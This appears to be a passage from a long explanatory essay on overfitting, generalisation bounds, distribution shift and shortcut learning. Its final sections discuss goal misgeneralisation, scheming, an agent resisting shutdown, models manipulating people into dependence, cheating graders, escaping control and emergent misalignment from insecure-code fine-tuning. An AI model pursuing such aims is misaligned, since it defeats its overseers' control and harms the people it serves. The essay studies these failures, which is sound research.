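A related surprise, called grokking, can appear late in training. A small network learning a task such as clock arithmetic may get every training example right early on while its test accuracy stays close to chance. If training continues, test accuracy can rise much later, sometimes to 100%. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats this as a race between memorising and generalising. Anyone who stopped training at the first large gap between training and test accuracy would have missed this improvement and concluded that the network had overfitted.

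### Wilson's reply that none of this is special

Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University thinks benign overfitting and double descent need not have surprised theorists. His paper *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces both with simple linear models and traces double descent back at least to a 1989 physics paper. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method with effectively infinitely many parameters, also showed the pattern Zhang found in networks trained on partly randomised labels.

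Wilson's explanation is what he calls a soft inductive bias. The classical way to prevent overfitting is to forbid complicated models, by allowing only straight lines, for instance. A soft bias allows every model but prefers some to others. Wilson's example is a polynomial f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … with a great many powers of x, fitted by minimising

misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1.

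The penalty increases with each higher power, so the fit uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. Wilson compared a quadratic, an ordinary 15th-degree polynomial and a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty on three problems of differing complexity. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two at every training set size. A 150th-degree polynomial with the same kind of penalty fitted simple data sensibly and could also fit pure noise exactly, much as Zhang's networks did.

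The effect is easy to see on the four points. The plain cubic predicted 0.10 at x = 5, where the truth is 5. Keep the cubic, but add a penalty of (w₀² + 100w₁² + 10,000w₂² + 1,000,000w₃²)/10,000. The best fit becomes approximately

y = 0.067 + 0.937x + 0.0135x² − 0.0022x³,

which predicts 4.82 at x = 5, almost as good as the straight line's 4.86. The model has as many parameters as before. Only its preferences have changed.

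However, this curve behaves well because it misses the points slightly, which is ordinary regularisation. Wilson gets benign overfitting by weighting the misfit term so heavily that the curve must pass through every point, so the penalty only affects which of the perfectly fitting curves is selected. Sterkenburg and colleagues insist on this distinction because classical theory justifies giving up some fit for simplicity but offers much less guidance on choosing between perfect fits.

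Nobody explicitly writes such a penalty into a deep network, but Wilson argues that a network's size has the same effect. After training, large networks tend to compress into smaller files than small networks do, and a larger share of their possible parameter settings fit the data in a simple way. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit its training data, and that network predicted about as well as normally trained ones. Some writers use such findings to argue against fears of scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later.

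### A guarantee that takes simplicity into account

Wilson also says that old theory already covers these cases. The bound for H candidate models came out at 24, on a scale that stops at 1, because it treated all the candidates alike. Suppose instead that we give each model h a weight π(h) before seeing any data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Allow each model a share δπ(h) of the total risk δ of being wrong. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each model and adding up the risks gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all the models at once,

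true error ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/π(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n].

A model that fits n examples well, and that had a high weight π(h) before training, will do nearly as well on new examples from the same source. A natural choice is to give more weight to models with shorter descriptions. If the trained network compresses to K bits, ln 1/π(h) is then about K ln 2, regardless of the number of parameters.

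PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this from a single model to a distribution ρ over models, chosen after training. One common form is

average true error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n],

where KL is the same measure of distance between distributions that Gao and colleagues used for reward models. The further training has to move from the weights chosen in advance, the weaker the guarantee.

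The first bound distinguishes Zhang's two cases. To reproduce 50,000 random labels from ten classes, a network must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them, since each label carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and no compression can reduce that total. The margin, given by the square root, is then about 1.07, so the bound guarantees nothing, as it should for random labels. A network trained on real labels that compressed to 2 kilobytes would have a margin of about 0.33. Wilson cites a sharper calculation by other researchers, which guarantees with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

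Large language models train on so much data that the margin can be small. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, has a K of 32 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and predicts), the margin is √(32 billion × 0.693 / 30 trillion), or 2.7 percentage points on the rate of wrong next-token guesses. This is only an illustration, because tokens in a text are not independent and a 4-bit copy may make more errors than the original. Wilson reports that researchers have adapted the bounds to handle this dependence and obtained meaningful guarantees for models with billions of parameters.

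Sterkenburg and colleagues accept the mathematics but think it explains less than Wilson suggests. The classical theorems concern the size of a whole class of models, whereas the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it. A curve that takes one line to describe in one notation may take a page in another. The new bounds are tight only if the models that fit real data have short descriptions in the chosen language. That is an unproven assumption about the world, even if it is called Occam's razor.

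This criticism of the explanation seems fair, but the guarantee still holds. Anyone can compress a trained network, count the bits and compute the bound. It remains unexplained why networks trained on photographs and text are so compressible.

### Text that a model sees only once

Language models mostly avoid overfitting in pretraining for a simpler reason. They train on most passages about once, while the image networks went through the same 50,000 pictures many times. A language model predicts each new batch of text before that text has influenced its parameters, so its loss on the batch is a fair estimate of its loss on other new text from the same source. The gap between training and test loss is therefore close to zero.

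Repetition removes this protection. On a second pass, the model has already learned from the passage, so a low loss may partly reflect memory. Web text contains many copies of popular passages, so developers who go through their collection only once can still show a model some passages hundreds of times.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models of various sizes can memorise by training them on random data. Random sequences contain no pattern to learn, so if a model can encode one in fewer bits than its true information content, the bits saved measure how much it memorised. The total memorised stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorised until they reached that limit. Given still more text, they memorised less of each passage and began to generalise. Morris and colleagues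 call this grokking too, though here the change comes from adding data instead of training for longer.

Others get lower figures with different methods. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter in models shown each fact 1,000 times, and estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found 0.78 bits per parameter in its set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits as the working range. The value depends on what one counts and how long the model is trained, but a factor of five makes little difference to the argument.

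At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model with 8 billion parameters could store 29 billion bits, or about 3.6 gigabytes. That is 0.002 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens, whereas even a good model typically needs a couple of bits to encode each next token. The 8-billion-parameter model can memorise some passages word for word, especially repeated ones, but only a tiny fraction of the whole text. By contrast, Zhang's Inception network had 1.65 million parameters and needed only about 0.1 bits in each to memorise all its random labels.

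The claim that large networks don't overfit covers two different situations. The image networks had ample capacity to memorise their training data but generalised anyway, and Wilson and the theorists tried to explain why. A language model in pretraining has far too little capacity to memorise its data, so a classical statistician would expect a small gap between training and test performance.

### OpenAI's held-out code

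The largest recent piece of evidence on pretraining came in November 2026, when OpenAI published results that companies normally keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors of data, and that developers should compare their models by how well they predict unseen text. OpenAI tested its models, before any reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

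The measure is log-perplexity, which is the same as pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Log-perplexity is the average over all the tokens.

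*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the faster rate, the typical probability given to the correct next token rises by about 17% a year, compared with about 2% before.

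Better memory of the training data could not by itself produce this improvement, because the code was not in that data. Pretraining is still making models better at predicting new material. Test error is falling, but the record doesn't include training loss on comparable code, so nobody can calculate the generalisation gap from it.

There are some doubts about the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. He also notes that the company admits its sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but thinks possible. A company that put more code into its training mix could lower its loss on code without improving as much elsewhere. These doubts apply more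 to the sudden acceleration than to the general direction.

For the question of overfitting, a more serious limitation is that the test covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar falling curve for Anthropic's models and emphasises that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

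Sutskever's complaint was about that later stage, so it could be right even for a model with a small gap in pretraining.

### Whether to keep the word

If a perfect fit to noisy data can be harmless, perhaps we should stop using the word "overfitting". It implies that a model failed because it followed its training data too closely, but in Zhang's experiment the fit was equally close whether the network predicted well or not. Sterkenburg and colleagues adopt Curth's suggestion and write "benign interpolation" instead of "benign overfitting". One could go further and just report the test error, then look for the cause in each case. The generalisation gap can't replace the test error, because if a fifth of all labels are unavoidably wrong, any model that fits its training labels exactly has a gap of at least 20 points, however much data it has.

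The reply is that textbook overfitting still happens and needs a name. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge many cases where interpolation leads to bad predictions and the classical account still applies. In language models, the obvious place to look is fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples, often going through the set several times. Many use an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of about 2 bits per adapter parameter on one small open model, which may be an underestimate. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 20 million bits, more than the 3.4 million needed to store a thousand 200-token examples uncompressed at 17 bits a token.

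Such an adapter could store its whole training set word for word, so we can't argue, as we can for pretraining, that it lacks the room to overfit. The random-label experiment showed that a model with room to memorise won't necessarily overfit, but developers who fine-tune on small sets still need held-out examples to check whether theirs has. The word "overfitting" is still worth keeping in the narrow sense that Curth proposed.

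### Fresh data from the same source

All this evidence concerns new examples of a familiar kind. CIFAR-10's test photographs come from the same collection as its training photographs. The bounds assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, and the argument about text seen once applies only to more text from the same stream. OpenAI's private code is new to its models, but they had been trained on a great deal of other code.

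In the four-point example, the line with spikes and the cubic both have zero training error and stay close to the truth between x = 0 and x = 3, so both are benign by the standard of this section. But at x = 5 the line with spikes predicts 4.86 and the cubic predicts 0.10. A preference for simplicity does not reliably pick the better curve either. Wilson's penalty, combined with the demand for an exact fit, selects a curve close to the cubic, which is the worse of the two. Someone who blames changed conditions for AI failures can therefore accept every result in this section.

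## The view that the fault lies in changed conditions, not overfitting

A model with no generalisation gap can still fail in use because its inputs come from a different distribution than its training data. People who blame changed conditions think this explains many failures attributed to overfitting. Zhao also lists distribution shift among the subjects that raise questions beyond classical generalisation theory.

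### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution of labelled examples has two parts: the probability of each input, P(x), and the probability of each answer given the input, P(y|x). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in P(x) alone covariate shift. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then used for a new user, who mostly agrees with them about what counts as spam but receives different mail.

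Many researchers use the term concept shift for a change in P(y|x), meaning that the right answer to the same input changes. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes a possible case. One collection of chest X-rays took its COVID-19 cases largely from scientific publications, which tend to show visible disease. Another relied on laboratory tests, so a patient whose lungs looked clear could still count as positive.

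The mix of groups can change too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Under 3% of its test images showed type V skin, the second-darkest of six types on a standard scale. Suppose such a model is right 60% of the time on type V skin and 80% of the time on all other types. It would score about 79% on that test set, but 62% in a clinic where nine patients in ten have type V skin. This is strictly a change in the inputs, but the average falls even though the model is as accurate as before on each group.

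### A shortcut that passes the held-out test

Suppose a model must give yes-or-no answers and can use either of two features. One is a shortcut that matches the right answer 95% of the time in the training and held-out data, but only half the time in the new setting. The other is sounder and matches the right answer 90% of the time everywhere.

| The model relies on | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy in the new setting |
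|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| The sounder feature | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model that uses the shortcut has a generalisation gap of zero and a shift gap of 45 points. It hasn't fitted any noise, and more data from the same source would only reinforce the shortcut. A careful developer who compared held-out scores would choose this model.

Using both features doesn't help. If their errors are independent, the features disagree on 14% of the training distribution, and the shortcut is right in about 68% of those cases, so the most accurate possible rule for that distribution always follows the shortcut. In the new setting, the features disagree half the time, and the sounder one is right in 90% of those cases.

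*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses performance on held-out images to distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. In this scheme, a rule that works on the training images but fails on held-out ones relies on overfitting features, while a shortcut works on both.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions varied. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the training images, so the data did not favour shape, and the network's inductive bias determined which rule it learned. They say a convolutional network could not have learned to rely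 on position, because it applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image.

Networks can learn similar shortcuts from photographs. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network that has learned to rely on grass may miss a cow on a beach. Collecting more photographs rarely removes the problem, because most of the new cows will also be on grass. Geirhos and colleagues add that these networks do generalise, but in ways nobody intended, with some confidently labelling abstract patterns as guitars.

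### Chest X-rays from another hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gets 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on held-out patients from the two hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

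Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and about 20% of those without it. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, and a network trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray was right more than 99.9% of the time. Among X-rays from the same hospital, where identifying the hospital could not help, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

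Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation directly by assembling groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out patients. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the held-out score rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The network design and the amount of data were the same each time, so it is hard to blame an over-flexible model. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 0.815 could plausibly be anything from 0.745 to 0.885.

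Shortcuts were even more predictive in the COVID-19 detectors' training data, because the positive and negative X-rays came from separate sources. Any consistent difference between the sources predicted the answer perfectly. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on such data and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

The researchers ruled out two other explanations. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, lost just as much performance, so excess flexibility was not the cause. Concept shift didn't explain the drop either, because it remained when they counted as positive only X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Editing the images gave more direct evidence. X-rays carry small markers showing the patient's left or right side, and swapping a marker typical of one source for one typical of the other changed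 the predicted odds of disease.

Testing at another hospital won't expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-ray was taken from, in both collections. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both, a network could rely on it and still pass the test at the other hospital.

### Underspecification

In the two-feature example, the wrong rule scored better on the held-out data. Often, though, different rules score equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently in other conditions.

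Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days, so early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this rate but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. Even with noise-free data and correct equations, the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure happens to start.

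D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common neural network for classifying images, on the thousand-class ImageNet collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters, among other things. They tested all 50 on ordinary held-out images, on heavily distorted versions of those images, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

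| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on distorted ones. D'Amour and colleagues argue that if the training data had led every network to learn the same wrong rule, identically trained networks should all have shown the same defects.

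But the networks lost an average of 56 points on pixelated images, far more than the 2.4-point spread among them. Random seeds explain why some copies did better than others, but they don't explain why all of them did badly. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative, however, because changing the seed produces only some of the models that would score equally well on the held-out test.

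The remedy depends on whether the held-out test is misleading or uninformative. In the two-feature example, where the test is misleading, a developer who insists on the sounder feature loses five points of held-out accuracy. In cases of underspecification, where the test is uninformative, a model that works better elsewhere may be just as accurate on held-out data, but the developer needs some other test to find it.

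### A bound on error in new conditions

Theorists have tried to extend the guarantees to a new distribution Q. The best-known result is due to Ben-David and colleagues. For yes-or-no predictions, and leaving out a term for sampling error,

error on Q ≤ error on P + ½d + λ.

Both extra terms depend on the class of models. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate on P and at some rate on Q, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error on P and error on Q that any single model in the class achieves.

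In a class that contains only the shortcut and the sounder feature, the two disagree on 14% of P and 50% of Q, so ½d is 0.36. The sounder feature has the smaller total error on P and Q, 0.10 + 0.10, so λ is 0.20. The bound for the shortcut is 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.61, and its actual error on Q is 0.50. The bound for the sounder feature is 0.66, although its actual error on Q is only 0.10. Both bounds are correct, but a developer who chose the model with the lower bound would choose the shortcut. The terms d and λ are the same for every model in the class, so only the error on P affects the ranking.

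The bound gives no guarantee when Q is unknown. Estimating d requires a sample of inputs from Q, which a developer can compare with the training inputs by training a classifier to tell them apart. Calculating λ also requires the correct answers on Q. Ben-David and colleagues concentrate on cases where λ is small, which is reasonable for spam because users mostly agree on what counts as spam. In a truly new situation, nobody knows whether any single model would do well on both the training data and Q.

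*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that similar inputs are not enough on their own for a model to work well in new conditions. Suppose two people receive exactly the same mail but disagree about 30% of the messages, which one considers spam and the other doesn't. Then d, the distance between their inputs, is zero, but any filter's error rates for the two people must add up to at least 30%.

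Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a stronger negative result for learners with no labelled examples from Q. Even if the rule linking inputs to answers stays the same, no learning method can guarantee success unless the two distributions have similar inputs and some model in the class does well on both.

### Shifts that the text does not reveal

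A developer who has unlabelled text from the new setting can try to correct for the shift by reweighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new text. This corrects only for differences that the model can detect. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) identifies two kinds of difference that reweighting misses. Some are not in the text, such as facts about the people who wrote or labelled it. Others are plain to a human reader but are lost when the model turns the text into a limited set of numbers.

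Lin and colleagues tested the standard correction on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, using competition maths problems and two altered versions of them. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic needed to solve the problems. The corrected estimates were too optimistic for both versions, and more so where the logic had changed. However, the researchers expected GPT-4.1 to have seen the original problems in training, so some of the drop in performance may come from that exposure rather than from the changes to the problems.

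Their proposed remedy is to add a margin for the worst case:

worst-case error = corrected estimate + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

A developer can use the data to estimate σ, which measures how poorly the detectable features predict the model's errors, and ν, which measures how unevenly the reweighting has to treat the examples. The other three factors describe how strongly the hidden differences affect the errors and the shift, and the developer has to assume values for them without labels from the new setting. Lin and colleagues tested training against this worst case on two collections of real text. It improved performance in the new setting up to a point, but assuming still stronger hidden differences made performance worse. The method makes the uncertainty explicit but can't measure the size of the hidden shift.

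### Whether a shortcut is overfitting to a dataset

These failures can still be called overfitting if we count hospitals instead of X-rays. Zech's network was trained on many thousands of X-rays, but they came from only two hospitals. It learned that one had far more pneumonia than the other, and it did worse at a third hospital. By this count it overfitted a sample of two, just as a language model trained on twenty kinds of task may overfit a sample of twenty. DeGrave and colleagues use similar language. They call the drop at new hospitals a "generalization gap" and say one of their precautions guards against "overfitting on domain-specific features".

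If the hospitals are a random sample from a larger population, Hoeffding's inequality makes this idea exact, with N as the number of held-out hospitals. For 100 held-out hospitals, there is at least a 95% chance that their average error rate is within about 14 percentage points of the population average. For two, the margin is 96 points, however many X-rays each hospital supplies. It is therefore better to collect data from more hospitals, even if each supplies fewer X-rays, and to hold out whole hospitals for testing.

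Recent work on detecting AI-written text gives this advice some support. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a detector on one benchmark of academic peer reviews. With the threshold set so that 1% of human-written texts would be flagged by mistake, it caught 99.9% of the AI-written texts in that benchmark's held-out set but only 3.4% in a benchmark with more varied topics. The detection rate fell less, though still substantially, when detectors were trained on nine of the second benchmark's ten topic areas and tested on the tenth. Training on several benchmarks together did not eliminate the drop on a new one. Both sides can accept this result, since a handful of benchmarks is still a very small sample.

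The argument against calling this failure overfitting is that a shortcut is a real regularity in the training distribution, while overfitting in the narrow sense means fitting noise. The usual remedies for fitting noise may therefore do nothing. For example, DeGrave's simpler models still relied on the shortcuts, as one would expect when a shortcut is itself a simple rule. Adding datasets won't help either if they all share the shortcut, and both X-ray collections might share one based on patients' sex.

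The term "overfitting" is more useful when developers can sample the conditions in which a system will be used. If a company has trained an X-ray model on data from two hospitals and plans to install it in fifty similar ones, calling the model "overfitted" identifies a problem the company can fix by first collecting data from a random ten of the fifty. The developer of a general-purpose AI system cannot sample next year's uses in the same way. Calling a failure in one of those uses "overfitting" suggests that a larger sample would have prevented it, but the relevant data did not exist when the system was trained.

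## The view that abilities carry over to new situations but goals may not

A pneumonia network that relies on the wrong features gives worse answers at a new hospital. A system that acts, such as a game-playing agent or a coding assistant, can instead keep its skills in the new situation and use them for something nobody wanted. Some alignment researchers consider this the more important failure and think the word "overfitting" obscures it.

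### Broken systems and misdirected ones

In a short 2019 note called *2-D Robustness*, Vladimir Mikulik distinguished two ways a system trained on some objective can do badly in a new situation. It may break down because nothing it learned works there, or it may still act competently but towards a different objective. Mikulik proposed measuring robustness as two quantities, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", instead of one.

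People usually imagine an overfitted system as broken. The cubic from the four-point example is broken at x = 5, where its prediction is useless for any purpose.

A single score can't separate the two failures. As a toy model, suppose a system's score on the intended objective is c × a, where c is how competently it acts in the new situation, from 0 to 1, and a is how well its aim agrees with the intended one, from −1 (directly opposed) to 1 (identical).

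| System in the new situation | c | a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Breaks down | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Competently pursues an unrelated aim | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Competently pursues a partly opposed aim | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.45 |

If all four systems scored 0.9 in training, the middle two have the same shift gap, even though one is incapable and the other is highly capable. The misdirected system may be worse because, as the last row shows, raising its competence from 0.4 to 0.9 lowers its score from −0.2 to −0.45. The same increase would raise the score of a system with the right aim.

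Mikulik concluded that more robustness is not always good, and that we might prefer some systems to be totally confused in new situations rather than competent at the wrong thing. For example, a sufficiently capable agent with the wrong objective might hinder people who try to shut it down. A reader of Mikulik's note added that failures of ability may disappear as models grow, while failures of alignment may get worse.

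The numbers in the table are hard to measure, although it is easy to make them up. Mikulik acknowledged that the two axes had no obvious measurable definition, while a single score such as the shift gap is simple to define.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration is a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues using CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that when the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation, which means that a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

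CoinRun generates its levels automatically, so an agent that had only memorised sequences of jumps would have got stuck. This agent had learned to play, but "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level. Going to the right-hand end was a shortcut, like relying on the position of the stars and moons in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues.

More levels of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) concludes that standard testing cannot give enough assurance that a widely deployed general-purpose system is safe, because networks that do equally well in training can behave differently elsewhere.

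If the coin were moved in some of the training levels, an agent that pursues it would earn more reward than one that always runs right, though perhaps only slightly more. For example, if the coin is moved in 2% of levels and the agent that always runs right misses it in half of those, that agent loses only 1% of the available reward.

### Correct feedback and the wrong aim

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that occurred even though the designers rewarded the right thing. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. It received a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake, and it could observe its rewards. During training, it shared the world with an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot.

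The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that followed a wrong order. The agent still followed it, steering skilfully around obstacles while collecting negative rewards. It could have responded to these rewards by exploring for the right order, but following the expert had always worked in training.

Shah and colleagues compared this failure with an ordinary breakdown, in which they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. Competently following the anti-expert led to a worse result. It brought a significantly negative total reward, while an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1.

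Sometimes an agent's own growing ability creates the new situation. In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually wiped out the trees and then earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to hold back.

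The effect doesn't require reinforcement learning either. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten worked examples of evaluating expressions, each with exactly two unknowns that the model had to ask the user about. The model coped well with one or three unknowns, but when asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked, "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if it had to ask at least one question before answering.

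### Why ability may have an advantage

These experiments show that goals can go wrong in new situations while abilities carry over, but not that we should expect this to happen often or that abilities generally carry over better than goals. In August 2026, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire gave reasons to expect abilities to carry over better in large models, and denied that overfitting is the main obstacle to keeping these models aligned.

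The Goodfire argument starts from the fact that training environments never work quite as their designers think, because they contain wrong labels, bugs and strategies nobody foresaw. General ability improves the score anyway, since good reasoning helps with almost any task. Even cheating the grader may require a model to be clever and persistent. If a developer meant to train a model on weather data but accidentally supplied Spanish Wikipedia, the model would still learn a lot.

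Good values have no such advantage and may even lower the score. For example, a model with something like human empathy that has to solve millions of calculus problems might spend some effort wondering whether this is the best way to help anyone. A model with a stranger aim that made it easier to concentrate on calculus would score slightly better, so training would favour it over the empathetic model the designers wanted.

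The second part of the argument is that, after training, a capable model can correct a false rule it learned but may not correct a bad goal. Suppose a model learned that the answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with 2. If it uses this rule while designing a bridge, its calculations will be inconsistent or its simulation will fail, and a capable model can trace the error and stop trusting the rule. Now suppose that training meant to make a model kind also made it want to make people dependent on it. The model may notice this wish, but no calculation will fail because of it. Whether the model tries to get rid of the wish depends on its other wishes, which may also be slightly wrong.

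Human evolution provides a comparison. Adrenaline helped our ancestors escape from predators but can make someone do worse in a maths exam, and people try to calm down because they want to pass. Sexual desire helped our ancestors reproduce. With contraception, it often doesn't lead to reproduction, but few people try to change their desire for that reason.

On this account, an overfitted model would be mistaken about what its trainers wanted. The Goodfire researcher is more worried about a model that understands what they wanted but has different goals. More examples would correct the mistake, but they wouldn't necessarily change the model's goals.

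The argument about self-correction is weaker for some abilities than for others, because feedback has to arrive in time to be useful. A compile error appears immediately, while a bad business strategy may look fine for a year. Even quick feedback did not stop the coding assistant in Sutskever's example from repeatedly bringing back a bug the user had already pointed out.

Values may also be easier to influence than the argument suggests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on text with different amounts of discussion about AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. So a model's conduct can depend on the broad body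 of text it is trained on as well as on the rewards it receives later. This fits the Goodfire claim that good values need deliberate work, though the work may be less precise and laborious than the post implies.

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, questions how much it matters if a model's aims are strange. Image classifiers respond to tiny alterations that would not fool a person, which suggests that they process images in a partly alien way, but they can still be reliable enough to use. Carlsmith thinks that if today's AI systems behave acceptably in new situations because of a tangle of strange drives, more powerful ones might too. In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith also points to a weakness in the comparison with evolution. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned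 into a motive, whereas a model trained on human writing probably has human-like concepts available.

That reply is persuasive for situations similar to those where AI systems already behave well. It is less reassuring about situations that only a much more capable system could encounter, such as a realistic chance to escape human control, because nobody has been able to observe how a system with such a mix of drives behaves in them.

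### Narrow training that spreads too far

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples of insecure computer code. According to *Selective Generalization*, this alone could push the models into "wildly misaligned outputs", an effect called emergent misalignment. This result is hard to describe as overfitting. Owain Evans, whose organisation TruthfulAI studies emergent misalignment, told Qureshi (2026) that apparently ordinary training can change a model's broader personality, values and goals.

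These models generalised far too broadly, whereas an overfitted model might reproduce the insecure code it had seen and behave as before, or a little worse, on everything else. Many rules fit a set of insecure programs, including "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "be harmful", and the models' behaviour was closer to the second.

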